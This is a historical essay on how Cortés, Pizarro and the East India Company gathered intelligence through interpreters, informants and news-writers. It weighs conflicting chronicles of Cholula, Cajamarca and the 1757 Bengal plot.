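If there was a plot, Malintzin's informant may have saved the expedition, and Moctezuma was using the Cholulans to do something he could later disown. HistoricalMX's *The Cholula Massacre* cites Townsend's article "Burying the White Gods" for the point that Cholula went to war with Cortés, and treats this as a sign that the Cholulans did not think he was a god. On this view, the Cholulans were enemies who reasonably decided to fight, and Cortés had good intelligence.

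Restall credits the Tlaxcalans with much more control. According to a review of his work in Not Even Past, a University of Texas history magazine, he argues that they, not Cortés, chose the route to Tenochtitlan after the fighting between them had stopped, including the detour to Cholula. Cortés then explained the massacre to the king as preventive. His letter contradicts part of this account, because in it the Mexica propose Cholula and the Tlaxcalans object. But Cortés was unlikely to tell the king that his allies were choosing his route. The warning could also have incited the Spaniards, because it led them to see every blocked street as part of an ambush.

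The Tlaxcalans had a motive. Cortés reports that Cholula had been Tlaxcala's friend until Moctezuma recently won it over with presents, and that he restored the friendship after the massacre. So Tlaxcala recovered an ally, and the Spaniards took the blame. Patheos' *When the Cholulteca Folded onto the Earth* describes five-hundredth-anniversary commemorations at Cholula that portrayed the inhabitants as innocent and the Castilians as brutal, and left out the thousands of indigenous attackers.

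A third possibility is that Cortés wanted a massacre and used whatever justification was available. Bartolomé de las Casas, the friar who campaigned against Spanish cruelty in the Americas, thought its only purpose was to spread fear. In that case the informants supplied a pretext and had little influence on the decision. Hassig describes the Spanish accounts of the conquest in general as "patently self-serving", because the conquerors hoped for royal rewards, and a foiled ambush would have looked better than an unprovoked killing.

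The evidence is too weak to establish whether there was a plot at Cholula, but it shows how little Cortés could check. He saw the stones and the pits himself, and he noticed that the food was getting worse. The explanation for these signs came from Tlaxcalans with a grudge, a woman whose words reached him through two interpreters, and a frightened man he had taken aside. In Tlaxcala he had compared seven or eight separate confessions warning of a night attack, and the attack then came. At Cholula he struck first, so nobody could find out whether the Cholulans would have attacked.

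### A better road and a false Moctezuma

Moctezuma's envoys had recommended a route from Cholula, but the Spaniards found the next stretch of road largely by themselves. Cortés was curious about a smoking volcano nearby and sent ten men up it with local guides. On the way they noticed another road, which the guides said led to Mexico and was better than the envoys' route. Further up, the men could see the lakes and the great city.

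When Cortés confronted the envoys, they agreed that the new road was shorter and flatter. They said they had not mentioned it because it crossed enemy territory, where they could not supply him with food. He later sent Spaniards to inspect the first road, and they found so many bridges and narrow passes that he concluded the Mexica had planned an ambush there. His men could see a road and its dangers for themselves, but they had needed a guide to tell them where it went.

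In the Nahua account in Lockhart's translation of *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 12*, Moctezuma sends a nobleman named Tzihuacpopocatzin with gifts of gold to meet the Spaniards on the road between the two mountains. The Spaniards secretly ask the Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans with them whether this is Moctezuma, and they answer that he is only someone representing him. When the Spaniards ask the nobleman, he says that he is Moctezuma, and they send him away with insults.

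In his letter, Cortés describes a visitor at about the same place whom someone identified to him as Moctezuma's brother, but he mentions no impostor. If the Nahua story of an impostor is true, his allies saved him from negotiating with the wrong man. No Spaniard could have caught the deception, since none of them had ever seen Moctezuma.

### Moctezuma's welcome

Cortés had now heard about Moctezuma from the ruler's subjects, enemies and envoys. Moctezuma's own words should have been better evidence than any of these accounts, but the version that reached the Spanish king is hard to trust.

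In Cortés's account, Moctezuma gave the speech indoors, after showing him to his quarters and returning with presents. Moctezuma said that a prince had once led his people from a distant land and then gone home. When the prince came back, they had married local women and refused to follow him. They had always expected his descendants to come and conquer them. Because Cortés came from the direction of the sunrise, and because of what he said about the king who had sent him, they believed that this king was their natural lord.

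In the Nahuatl version of the speech in Lockhart, Moctezuma speaks outdoors, where he and Cortés meet, and mentions neither the wandering prince nor the king across the sea. He names five earlier Mexica rulers who had looked after the city for Cortés. Both versions include a prophecy about a rightful lord, but in the Nahuatl that lord is Cortés himself.

The Nahua writers' agreement with Cortés is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had lived among friars and heard Spanish stories of the conquest for decades. Díaz del Castillo agrees with Cortés that Moctezuma visited the Spaniards' quarters after dinner, but in his account Moctezuma begins his speech by saying he is pleased to have such valiant gentlemen in his house.

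In Cortés's account, Moctezuma concludes, partly from what the Spaniards have told him about their king, that Charles is the sovereign his people have been expecting. Cortés says he tried especially to confirm this belief in his reply. He probably added some details to the account later. For example, Moctezuma opens his robes, pinches his arms and declares that he is flesh and bone and can be touched. This is close to what the risen Christ tells his disciples in Luke's Gospel, and Cortés quotes the Gospels elsewhere in the letter.

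Other parts are easier to believe. Moctezuma warns Cortés not to trust the Cempoalans and Tlaxcalans, some of whom were former subjects trying to win Cortés's favour, and denies their story that his houses had walls of gold. Cortés gained nothing by telling the king that his allies exaggerated, and the complaint fits what they had been doing since he was on the coast.

Cortés reports that Moctezuma, by then his prisoner, repeated the legend in a second speech some weeks later. In this account, Moctezuma told the assembled governors of the neighbouring cities to obey the Spanish king, and they all wept and agreed. A notary recorded the act in front of Spanish witnesses. The document would have been very useful to Cortés, but it was presumably among the papers he lost. Even if an interpreter conveyed Moctezuma's words accurately, Cortés could have changed them when he wrote his account a year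 later.

### Questioning a captive

Cortés explains the seizure of Moctezuma largely by what he had seen himself. After six days in Tenochtitlan, he thought that a ruler that powerful could destroy the Spaniards if they annoyed him. His pretext was news from Veracruz that had reached him in Cholula. A lord named Qualpopoca had asked for four Spaniards as an escort and killed two of them, and captives from his city blamed Moctezuma. Moctezuma sent for Qualpopoca, who came with his sons and fifteen other men and denied acting on Moctezuma's orders. When the Spaniards were about to burn them alive, they all said that Moctezuma had ordered it. Cortés reports both answers and treats the second as true, though men facing death might have said anything.

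Once Cortés held Moctezuma captive, he could question him directly. When he asked where the gold came from, Moctezuma sent officials to show Spaniards the rivers. When he asked where he could find a harbour, Moctezuma did not know of one but had the whole coast painted on cloth. Ten Spaniards, including pilots, followed this chart until they found a river deep enough for ships.

Moctezuma's best information was about Texcoco, a neighbouring city whose ruler, Cacamatzin, was refusing to obey. He advised Cortés against war because he had several of Cacamatzin's leading men in his pay, which no scout could have discovered. These men persuaded Cacamatzin to attend a meeting at a lakeside palace, seized him and took him away by boat.

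The expeditions for gold and a harbour also led the Spaniards to two more of Moctezuma's enemies, whom he had not told them about. A mountain lord named Coatelicamar was willing to let the Spaniards into his territory, but not their Mexica companions, who were his enemies. The Mexica said that he meant to kill the Spaniards once they were alone. The Spaniards hesitated, then went without the Mexica, and Coatelicamar showed them his gold and offered his land to the king. The ruler of the province with the harbour also let the Spaniards in and barred the Mexica. The Spaniards must still have needed an interpreter, but they learned of both lords' hostility by arriving with Moctezuma's servants and seeing them turned away.

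## Did Pizarro's interpreters shape the capture and death of Atahualpa?

Pizarro had captives learning Spanish for years before he invaded, whereas Cortés came across Malintzin by chance after he had landed. In 1527 Pizarro's pilot, Bartolomé Ruiz, met a large sailing raft carrying about twenty people while exploring the Pacific coast, and eleven of them jumped into the sea. According to a report from that year quoted in Rojas (2013), *Primeros contactos Quechua-castellanos*, Ruiz kept three of the others to be interpreters, treated them well and put the rest ashore. The Spaniards named the three Martín, Felipe and Francisco, though chroniclers mostly use the diminutives Martinillo, Felipillo and Francisquillo.

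Francisco de Xerez, Pizarro's secretary, counted six captives. Other writers say Pizarro himself took two boys from the town of Tumbes in 1528. Both accounts may be true, in which case we can't be sure which group Felipillo and Martinillo came from.

Pizarro took some of his captives to Spain when he went to ask for the right to conquer Peru. Ferreiro Vázquez (2013), in *El destino del Tahuantinsuyo en manos de un intérprete*, dates their stay from June 1529 to January 1530, while Coca Vargas (2022), in *Comunicación e interpretación en los Comentarios reales*, cites a figure of two years. Two years is too long if they travelled with Pizarro, who left Panama in 1528 and sailed from Spain in January 1530.

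### Where they came from and what they spoke

The chroniclers disagree about Felipillo's origins. Garcilaso de la Vega, the son of a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman, calls him a commoner from the island of Puná who was barely twenty-two at Cajamarca. Guaman Poma, an Andean writer of the same period, says he was a Huancavilca, from the coast around Puná. Two Spanish historians, Gómara and Herrera, say he came from Poechos, further south. Juan de Betanzos, who married into the Inca royal family, mentions an unnamed interpreter who went to Spain as a child. That interpreter can't be Garcilaso's Felipillo, who would have been about nineteen at the time.

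Martinillo had a higher rank. James Lockhart, who studied the men of Cajamarca, says Martinillo came from a noble family at Poechos, and Ferreiro Vázquez follows him. Martinillo was a nephew of the ruler of Poechos, Maizabilica, and grew up hearing Quechua, the language of the Inca state.

Felipillo probably had a harder time. Rojas thinks he spoke Huancavilca or Tallán at home, depending on where he came from, and learned Quechua second and Spanish third. Most people on the north coast did not speak Quechua, but their rulers did, because the Incas required it. So one interpreter who spoke Spanish and Quechua could serve Pizarro at any court on his route, whereas Cortés had needed a chain of two or more.

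Rojas argues that none of the captives became fully bilingual, since they learned under duress, among soldiers and without teachers. The writer of the 1527 report thought the three had picked up Spanish very well, but he may only have meant that they quickly learned everyday words.

### How Pizarro heard about the brothers' war

Rojas credits the captives with giving Pizarro his most up-to-date information about Inca politics. They can't have told him much about the war between Atahualpa and his brother Huascar, because they had left home by 1528. An official in the highland town of Caxas told the Spaniards in 1532 that Atahualpa had taken the district from Huascar only a year earlier.

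Ferreiro Vázquez thinks Pizarro discovered the war between Atahualpa and his brother at Tumbes, which he found in ruins in 1532. But Xerez, whom Ferreiro Vázquez cites, writes that local people told the Spaniards an epidemic and a war with the chief of Puná had emptied the town. Over the next few months, people on the coast told Pizarro that Atahualpa was the greatest lord in the country and was at Cajamarca, ten or twelve days' journey away. Xerez first mentions the brother when he describes the October visit to Caxas by Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains, about a month before the Spaniards reached Cajamarca.

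In Xerez's version, the official, who collected tribute for Atahualpa, told Soto that Atahualpa had rebelled against his brother and committed cruelties every day. This is a strange thing for Atahualpa's own official to say, so Soto, the interpreter or Xerez may have added the judgement. The Spaniards understood that two brothers were fighting, but Xerez calls Huascar "the Cuzco" and his father "the old Cuzco", apparently taking the name of the capital for the name of its ruler.

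Pizarro immediately used the news that Atahualpa was at war. He told an envoy whom Soto had brought back from Atahualpa that he knew about the war and would come to help Atahualpa as a friend and brother. Other informants gave more alarming reports. One chief said that Atahualpa had an army of fifty thousand men and had killed four thousand of the chief's five thousand people. Pizarro's brother Hernando tortured another man, who said that Atahualpa meant to kill the Spaniards and had posted troops at the foot of the mountains, at the top and at Cajamarca. When the Spaniards climbed the pass, nobody was defending it.

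In the mountains, another envoy gave Atahualpa's account of the war with his brother Huascar. Their father had left Atahualpa the province of Quito, Huascar had attacked him to take it, and Atahualpa's captains had now captured Huascar. Pizarro replied with congratulations and another offer of help. According to Xerez, Pizarro thought the envoy was trying to frighten him.

Pizarro had also sent ahead a local lord, who refused to go as a spy but agreed to go as a messenger. When this man came back, he found one of Atahualpa's envoys with Pizarro and grabbed him by the ears. He called the envoy a liar, saying that Atahualpa was camped outside Cajamarca with a large army and had refused to see or feed him. The envoy replied that Atahualpa was fasting. Pizarro scolded his messenger in public but privately believed him.

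The interpreters often summarised conversations with Atahualpa's envoys. After one long speech, Pizarro asked the interpreters what the envoy had said, and they answered that it was much the same as the day before, with many more arguments about his lord's greatness. Garcilaso complains that at an earlier embassy the interpreter reduced a long, carefully phrased speech to a few badly arranged words. Pizarro learned that Atahualpa was offering peace, but missed most of the detail.

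In *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, Covey points out that by the time Pizarro reached Cajamarca, he knew from coastal lords and Inca messengers that Huascar had been the acknowledged ruler. He seized Atahualpa anyway. The Spaniards then hoped to meet Huascar, but Atahualpa's men killed Huascar on the way. Covey thinks Pizarro then found it convenient to treat Atahualpa as the Inca ruler while building alliances with other claimants.

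### Who interpreted at Cajamarca?

Pizarro arrived on 15 November 1532 and sent Soto, then Hernando, to Atahualpa's camp outside the town. The next day Atahualpa came into the main square, where the friar Vicente de Valverde spoke to him. The table follows the passages that Ferreiro Vázquez collects. Diego de Trujillo, Miguel de Estete and Pedro Pizarro were members of the expedition.

| Writer | At Cajamarca? | Interpreter in the camp | Interpreter in the square |
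|---|---|---|---|
| Xerez | Yes | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Trujillo | Yes | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Estete | Yes | Martinillo | Martinillo |
| Pedro Pizarro | Yes | Martinillo | Martinillo, with the soldier Hernando de Aldana |
| Betanzos | No | Unnamed | Unnamed |
| Herrera | No | Felipillo | Felipillo |
| Garcilaso | No | Felipillo | Felipillo |

Guaman Poma, who was not there either, labels the interpreter "Felipe" in his drawing of the square, as Coca Vargas notes. Martinillo is the better candidate because Estete agrees with Pedro Pizarro, who wrote almost forty years later, and no eyewitness in the table names Felipillo. In Betanzos's account, an informant tells Atahualpa that the interpreter comes from settlers under Maizabilica. Ferreiro Vázquez thinks this refers to Felipillo, but the description fits Maizabilica's nephew at least as well.

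At the camp, Atahualpa kept his eyes on the ground and let a noble answer Soto. When Soto introduced Hernando as Pizarro's brother, Atahualpa looked up and said that Maizabilica had told him the Spaniards were putting chiefs in chains. Hernando called Maizabilica a scoundrel and a liar. If Martinillo was interpreting, he had to translate his uncle Maizabilica's accusation and then Hernando's insult, and we don't know how he worded either.

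Trujillo remembered that Hernando got tired of waiting for Atahualpa and ordered the interpreter to "tell the dog to come out at once". Atahualpa later offered the captains maize beer, so perhaps the interpreter had put it more politely. The captains claimed to be fasting but eventually drank. In Garcilaso's version, Felipillo explains the drink as a sign of peace and brotherhood. According to Covey, the beer meant that Atahualpa regarded the strangers as his subjects. The interpreter could have translated the invitation perfectly without the captains realising what they had accepted.

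### The friar and the book

*The Christian Book Episode*, an essay on the scene, quotes Xerez's account in English. In that account, Valverde approached with a cross in one hand and a Bible in the other. He said he taught the things of God and that God's words were in the book, and he asked Atahualpa to be the Christians' friend and go and speak to Pizarro. Atahualpa asked for the book but couldn't open it, and when Valverde reached out to help, Atahualpa struck his arm. Atahualpa then opened the book himself and threw it several paces away. He said he knew the Spaniards had mistreated his chiefs and taken cloth from his storehouses. Valverde answered that some Indians had taken the cloth without Pizarro's knowledge. Atahualpa said, "I will not leave this place until they bring it all to me."

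Other writers give Valverde a harsher speech. Pedro Pizarro has him formally summon Atahualpa to accept Christ's law and serve the king, and Agustín de Zárate, writing in 1555, adds a threat of war by fire and sword. These versions sound like the Requirement, a text the Spanish had used since 1513 to demand submission to the king and the Church. Rojas regards the Requirement as a declaration of war and wonders whether some Spaniards deliberately left it out of their accounts. Xerez, as Francisco Pizarro's secretary, had a reason to make the friar sound friendly. According to Coca Vargas, historians still don't agree on whether the book was a Bible, a breviary or the Requirement.

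The writers who were not there tell the story in very different ways:

- Pedro Cieza de León, who wrote his history in Peru about twenty years later, says Atahualpa understood everything well through the interpreter. But Ríos Castaño also quotes him as saying that Atahualpa threw the book without knowing what it was, and that the Spaniards should have explained it another way.
- Betanzos doubts that the interpreter could explain the speech. In his version, the interpreter says that Valverde is a son of the Sun, that the Sun has sent him to tell Atahualpa not to fight, and that Atahualpa must obey Pizarro, who is another son of the Sun. The interpreter says that all this is in the book, which he calls a painting.
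- Guaman Poma has Atahualpa reject Christianity and throw the book down. Valverde then calls on the Spanish knights to attack these enemies of the faith.
- Garcilaso has Atahualpa ask for a better interpreter and complain that he might as well be talking to farm animals. Nobody throws the book. Valverde drops it when shouting from the crowd frightens him.

*The Christian Book Episode* raises the possibility that someone invented the story to persuade the emperor that the Incas needed civilising, and that later writers copied it from the first account. That could explain why the book appears in the accounts, but not why the stolen cloth does, since a writer trying to justify the conquest had no need to have Atahualpa accuse the Spaniards of theft. The complaint also fits what Atahualpa had said in the camp the day before, and Covey accepts that he demanded compensation for plunder and deaths.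 If Xerez is right, the interpreter could handle an argument about stolen goods.

A better interpreter would probably not have saved Atahualpa, because the Spaniards had prepared the ambush before Valverde spoke. Covey describes them placing guns on a platform and hiding horsemen in the buildings while their envoys were still at the camp offering military help. The Spaniards then waited in position all night and all the next day. Even if Atahualpa had understood Valverde perfectly and agreed to go to Pizarro, he would have become Pizarro's captive.

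The interpreters contributed more through their earlier work. For weeks they had carried offers of friendship between the two sides, and Atahualpa believed these enough to enter the square with unarmed attendants. Pizarro's offers were false, but the interpreters seem to have translated them well enough.

### Explaining the Trinity in Quechua

Garcilaso gives two examples of mistakes by the interpreter, Felipillo. When Valverde spoke of God as three in one, Felipillo said "God three and one are four", adding up the numbers to make sense of them. For the doctrine that everyone sinned in Adam, he said that all the people in the world, born and unborn, had once been together and had heaped their sins on Adam. Garcilaso did not think Felipillo mistranslated on purpose. He says Felipillo spoke like a parrot, had been baptized without any instruction, and had learned his Spanish from soldiers,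 mostly by hearing them swear.

Garcilaso wanted readers to trust his command of Quechua, so he had a motive for making the interpreter look incompetent. Coca Vargas points out that in several of Garcilaso's scenes the Spaniards and Incas understand each other without any mention of an interpreter. Garcilaso says he got the arithmetic mistake from the knotted cords on which Cajamarca kept its annual records, but it would be surprising if the cords had preserved the wording of a mistranslation.

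A learner could still plausibly have made these mistakes. Garcilaso notes that Quechua had no words for Trinity, Holy Spirit, faith, grace or sacrament, so even a fluent interpreter would have had to borrow Spanish words or invent an explanation. In 1584, half a century after Cajamarca, a Church council's work led to a printed catechism in Spanish, Quechua and Aymara. Rojas cites an eighteenth-century complaint that friars at Otuzco, in northern Peru, had lived there for more than twenty years without learning either Quechua or the local language.

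Everyday requests could be misunderstood too. Guaman Poma says that when Spaniards asked for water, people brought firewood. When the Spaniards shouted "anda, puto", a crude way of telling someone to get moving, people brought copper and gourds, because the phrase sounded like the Quechua words for them.

Both interpreters could probably have told Atahualpa that Valverde was a priest, that he served a distant king and that he wanted Atahualpa to obey, but they would have struggled to explain why. Betanzos's version is plausible because an interpreter with no word for the Christian God might well have used the Sun, and the friar whom the Spaniards called "father" could easily have become the Sun's son. The Inca ruler himself claimed descent from the Sun, so Atahualpa would have heard two strangers claiming his own rank and then giving him orders.

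Dialect was another obstacle. Rojas thinks that Atahualpa had learned the noble Quechua of Cuzco from his teachers, while Felipillo knew the northern variety. Malintzin, by contrast, could speak to Moctezuma as his own nobles did. In Garcilaso's account, Atahualpa notices the problem, switches to the northern variety and pauses after each part of his answer. He has gathered that he must acknowledge five persons, including the emperor Charles, and asks why he owes tribute to Charles rather than to God or the first man. If Atahualpa said anything like this, he had understood that the Spaniards were demanding his submission, even if he had not understood the theology.

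### The report of an army

Atahualpa paid a ransom of a room full of gold, and more in silver. The conquerors then killed him, and Sancho's *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* gives their explanation that he had been planning treason. Their evidence was a report that an Inca army was coming to attack them on his orders.

Many chroniclers blame Felipillo for this report. Cieza says he had fallen in love with one of Atahualpa's wives and could not have her while Atahualpa lived. Betanzos, who again does not name the interpreter, says that Atahualpa caught him with her and told him that, if Atahualpa were free, he would wipe out the interpreter's family and his whole people. In Betanzos's account, the interpreter then spread the story of the army. Pedro Pizarro thought Felipillo also twisted what witnesses said at the trial, and Guaman Poma says he misreported Atahualpa's plea for mercy.

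Ferreiro Vázquez considers Felipillo's deceit the one point on which the witnesses and chroniclers agree. But Rojas calls the love story unproven and thinks Zárate started it in 1555, though by Rojas's own dates Gómara's version came out three years earlier. Rojas also doubts that anyone could have got near Atahualpa's women, given the punishments for trying. At Caxas, the Spaniards had seen men hanging by their feet because one of them had slept with a woman in Atahualpa's service. But this objection is weaker for the time of Atahualpa's captivity, when, as he points out in Betanzos's story, he could no longer punish anybody.

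Even if Felipillo did invent the army, Pizarro had two ways to check. In Betanzos's account, Pizarro questioned Atahualpa, who denied it, and another interpreter said that Felipillo had made it up. Pizarro also sent Soto to look for the army, but did not wait for his report. Cieza de León (2018), in *Crónica del Perú (Tercera Parte)*, a modern edition of his history, calls the news of the army false in a chapter heading. He adds that Pizarro broke his sworn agreement "with great cruelty and little justice". According to the next chapter heading, Soto had seen no warriors, and Atahualpa was already dead when he returned.

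Rojas concludes that Pizarro had always planned the killing. He argues that Pizarro sent Soto and Hernando away because they were Atahualpa's main defenders. This is possible, but Hernando was taking the king's share of the treasure to Spain, and sending Soto to look for an army makes more sense if Pizarro had not yet decided to kill Atahualpa. Rojas also counts as evidence the threat of war that Valverde made in the square, but a threat to make war on a ruler who refuses to submit does not show a plan to execute him after he has paid a ransom.

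Money provides a stronger motive. Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's partner, had arrived with more men, who received no share of the ransom. Zárate says that as long as Atahualpa lived, Pizarro's men could claim any new gold as part of the ransom. Yet he says Almagro suggested guarding Atahualpa more closely or putting him on a ship. Garcilaso describes a dispute between a majority who wanted to kill Atahualpa and others who wanted to send him to Spain for trial. Mediators settled it by arguing that his death would secure the kingdom.

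The Spaniards may also have been afraid. Atahualpa still had armies in the field, and his men had killed Huascar while he was a prisoner. Rojas concedes that villages preparing a revolt would have hidden it from Spanish visitors. Pizarro had also punished reported plots before. On Puná, his interpreters told him that the chief was gathering warriors, so he seized the chief and later burned or beheaded the men the chief blamed. On the Chira river, he burned a chief and his leading men after another report of a conspiracy.

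Felipillo's story, if it was his, probably helped those who wanted Atahualpa dead win the argument. It did not force Pizarro to act, and it later gave the Spaniards someone else to blame.

### What became of them

Almagro later condemned Felipillo to death. Gómara says that before he died, Felipillo confessed to falsely accusing Atahualpa so that he could safely sleep with one of Atahualpa's wives. Gómara never went to Peru, and Rojas doubts the confession happened. In Peru, *felipillo* is still an insult for someone who betrays his own people, and Ríos Castaño found newspapers and opponents calling President Alejandro Toledo one.

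Martinillo did much better, according to *7 myths of the spanish conquest 2*, a reader's notes on Restall's book. The Spaniards granted him a share of the Cajamarca treasure, but Pizarro cheated him of it. He later received an *encomienda* (a grant of native tribute and labour), called himself don Martín Pizarro, and lived in Lima for many years.

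## How did the East India Company learn what went on at Indian courts?

Cortés and Pizarro had to find interpreters before they could learn anything about the courts they overthrew. The Company had traded in Bengal for over a century before it overthrew anyone there, and William Watts ran its trading post at Kasimbazar, just outside the nawab's capital, Murshidabad. He had run it since at least 1752, the date of one of his letters in the notes to Fisher's *The Office of Akhbār Nawīs* (1993), a study of Indian news-writers.

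In 1756 a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, invited Watts to a meeting and arrested him. He then took the trading post and captured Calcutta, the Company's main settlement in Bengal. He released Watts in July. Clive and Admiral Charles Watson retook Calcutta in January 1757, and the nawab agreed to a treaty. Watts went back to court to make sure the nawab kept it.

The fullest account of what Watts learned there is *Memoirs of the Revolution in Bengal, Anno Dom. 1757*, published anonymously in London in 1760. One library catalogue credits it to John Campbell, a British writer, and notes that some people attribute it to Watts, while the Library of Congress lists both men. The book refers to Watts in the third person and praises nearly everything he did. It also reproduces two drafts of the secret treaty he negotiated, so the writer probably had his help or his papers.

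### The nawab's secretary

Britain and France were at war in 1757, and the Company wanted to take the French settlement at Chandernagore, upriver from Calcutta. The nawab wanted both sides to stay neutral in his territory. When the French admitted that they had no authority to sign a neutrality agreement, Watts persuaded the nawab that they had insulted him, and the nawab angrily ordered a letter to Watson. Watts had already won over the secretary who would write it. The secretary tacitly permitted an attack by asking Watson to be merciful to the French once he had beaten them, and sent the letter before the nawab could reconsider.

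The letter reached Watson during a council of war and ended an argument over neutrality, which some officers still favoured because the nawab opposed the fighting. The nawab soon changed his mind and wrote to Clive repeatedly, reportedly ten times in one day, but the Company took Chandernagore on 23 March. According to the *Memoirs*, Watson and Clive would not have attacked without the letter. The secretary gave Watts some control over the wording and timing of the nawab's orders, though he may not have told him any secrets on this occasion.

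Watts also learned of the nawab's secret dealings with the French. He reported that the nawab had hired the escaped French soldiers for 10,000 rupees a month, and had written to Charles de Bussy, a French commander in southern India, offering him twenty lakh (two million) rupees to march into Bengal. At the rate given in the *Memoirs*, that was £250,000. The *Memoirs* does not say who told Watts about the letter, but the secretary is an obvious candidate.

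Other news reached Watts because the nawab wanted it to. He told several ministers that he would behead or impale Watts if English troops moved, expecting them to repeat it, and they did. The nawab's own sources were not always reliable. He heard that the Kasimbazar garrison had grown to five hundred men, but when the Company let his officers inspect it, they found about fifty.

### Who approached whom?

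According to the *Memoirs*, by late April the nawab's senior men feared him and could see that the others did too, but none dared to say so to another. Some thought the Company would reward them for revealing his plans.

An officer named Yar Lutf Khan tried first. He sent Watts several messages saying he had something important to tell him. The nawab's spies were watching Watts so closely that a meeting could have ruined both men. After some days, Watts sent in his place Omichund, a merchant who had lost money and goods when the nawab sacked Calcutta. Yar Lutf Khan told Omichund that the nawab meant to attack the English as soon as he could. He offered to change sides if the Company would make him ruler of Bengal, and promised it land and enough cash to compensate the people of Calcutta.

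Watts passed this on to the Select Committee, the small group that ran the Company's affairs in Calcutta. He added his own assessment of the nawab's mood and of the leading officers' characters, circumstances and connections, but he did not recommend an answer. The committee told him to keep the talks going and promise nothing.

Soon afterwards Mir Jafar, a commander who had married the sister of the previous nawab, sent a trusted man to Watts. The man said that most of the principal officers were disaffected. Mir Jafar was so afraid of assassination that whenever he had to visit the nawab, he kept his troops under arms with his son at their head. He and three others, including the minister Rai Durlabh, had already decided to depose the nawab if the English would back a replacement. Watts advised Clive that Mir Jafar was a better choice than Yar Lutf Khan because he was abler, had a better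 reputation and knew more people. Watts also doubted that the plotters would dare to act without English troops.

In this account, the plotters recruited the Company. That was a convenient claim for a British writer in 1760, and this one insisted that the Company's servants had no political ambitions and thought only of trade. Watts had also bribed the nawab's secretary some weeks before anyone approached him. But if Watts had gone looking for a pretender, it is hard to explain why he would have begun with a man he then recommended against.

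The account is probably incomplete as well. Historians usually give a large part in the plot to the Jagat Seths, the great banking family of Murshidabad, but they do not appear in the book's account of the negotiations, where Omichund is the only businessman.

Once the offers had arrived, the Company set the terms. Clive sent Watts a draft treaty on 2 May, and Watts worked out the sums. Mir Jafar agreed to pay 177 lakh rupees, or about £2.2 million at the rate in the *Memoirs*, to the Company and the inhabitants of Calcutta. Rai Durlabh objected that the treasury might not hold that much and proposed splitting whatever was there. When he realised that a split would cost him his commission on the payments, he signed the original terms.

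Omichund was meanwhile working for himself. On 16 May he told the nawab in confidence that the English had discovered his dealings with Bussy and were about to make a deal with the French at his expense. The first claim was true, which made the second easier to believe. The grateful nawab ordered that Omichund be repaid the four lakh rupees he was owed and given back his lost property. According to the *Memoirs*, Omichund then left town and revealed the real secret. Watts's draft treaty had set aside thirty lakh for him, but the signed version gave him nothing.

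By June the nawab had dismissed Mir Jafar from his post as paymaster, and troops surrounded Mir Jafar's house. Watts got in by travelling in a covered litter of the kind used to carry women. On the evening of 5 June he saw the treaty, which Mir Jafar had signed and sworn to on the Koran and on his son's head.

This intelligence was excellent, but Clive still could not be sure how useful it was. Mir Jafar rejoined the nawab's army before the battle, and the Company's leaders doubted that he would act. They knew what he had promised, who was with him and why he was afraid, but nobody at court could tell them how he would behave once the fighting started.

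### News-writers and runners

Watts was relying on a few contacts, some of whom had come to him. Indian rulers, by contrast, had for generations employed professional news-writers (*akhbar nawis*), who were posted at distant courts and towns and sent back regular reports. One historian whom Fisher cites dates the posting of an official reporter in every province to 1586, under the Mughal emperor Akbar. Niccolao Manucci, an Italian who lived in seventeenth-century India, wrote that the chief diarist at the imperial court sat close enough to watch the emperor eat. Manucci also wrote that the emperor's wives had a part in handling the newsletters, which Fisher takes as a sign of how much the newsletters mattered.

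Reports also came from *harkaras*, who were runners, messengers and spies. They answered to a superintendent of posts and intelligence, who had to hand their reports to the chief minister unopened. An emperor could therefore compare a news-writer's account of a town with a harkara's, and the superintendent could not alter one to match the other.

The system outlasted the emperors' power. As the provinces became more or less independent in the eighteenth century, their rulers employed news-writers and sent them to each other's courts. The Peshwa, the minister who led the Maratha states from Poona, in western India, had a hereditary agent in Delhi, who wrote in Marathi and often referred his employers to the Persian newsletters for details. Fisher finds that the Persian newsletters tended to follow a formula, whereas the Marathi ones were more likely to include an interpretation of the news.

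Reporters' pay varied widely. In 1763 the emperor appointed Sher Shakir Khan as reporter and paymaster for Bengal and Bihar on 2,000 rupees a month, about £250 at the rate in the *Memoirs*, plus a large grant of land revenue. But the nawab governed Bengal in name and the Company controlled it by force, so Khan introduced himself to both and asked for their support. Lower down the scale, according to Fisher, a correspondent of the Peshwa's in Delhi appealed for funds in 1769 and was still asking in 1788.

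The Company could easily enter this system because other rulers were already using it. It began by asking people it knew for news. Between 1767 and 1772 these included the raja of Banaras, a courtier of the emperor, and Shitab Rai, the deputy governor of Bihar, whom it asked "as a friend". The nawab of Arcot, in the south, also sent newsletters to Calcutta. Fisher suspects that the nawab was trying to win over the governor-general, because the Company's governor in nearby Madras was his opponent.

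The Company also had its own news-writers. Lala Jawahar Lal reported from Rohilkhand, a region east of Delhi, before the war there in 1774, and then from Rampur, the capital, for about twelve years afterwards. Fisher names nineteen towns where the Company eventually had news-writers, including Lucknow, Jaipur and Amritsar, and also Kabul, Herat and Bukhara, far beyond the territory it governed. Six more writers travelled with rulers' camps.

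### From Nagpur to Calcutta

One of these reports reached Calcutta on 21 June 1780 from Nagpur, the capital of the Maratha ruler Madhoji Bhonsle. Madhoji's son Chimnaji was away with an army in Orissa, next to Bengal, and had sent his father twelve messengers. According to the report, eleven of them had been killed, and nobody knew who now had the letters.

Fisher does not name who wrote the account. News-writers usually had a place at court and recorded what happened there, so the writer may have heard the news when the twelfth messenger arrived, or when someone noticed that the other messengers had not arrived.

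Someone then had to carry the Nagpur report roughly a thousand kilometres through country where messengers were evidently getting killed. Fisher calculates that the Peshwa's letters travelled from Delhi to Poona at about 60 kilometres a day, probably because one messenger or party went the whole way. At that rate the report would have taken more than two weeks. By 1789 the Company had stationed relays of runners along some routes, a system known as a *dak*, and these could cover nearly 200 kilometres a day. A relay could have brought the report in five or six days.

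The Company's Persian office in Calcutta translated the report from the Nagpur court into English, and the translation fills seventeen pages of the office's records. If the court discussed the matter in Marathi and the writer reported it in Persian, the governor-general was reading a third version. Cortés also relied on a chain of interpreters, but the Company, unlike him, could check the Persian text when a passage seemed odd.

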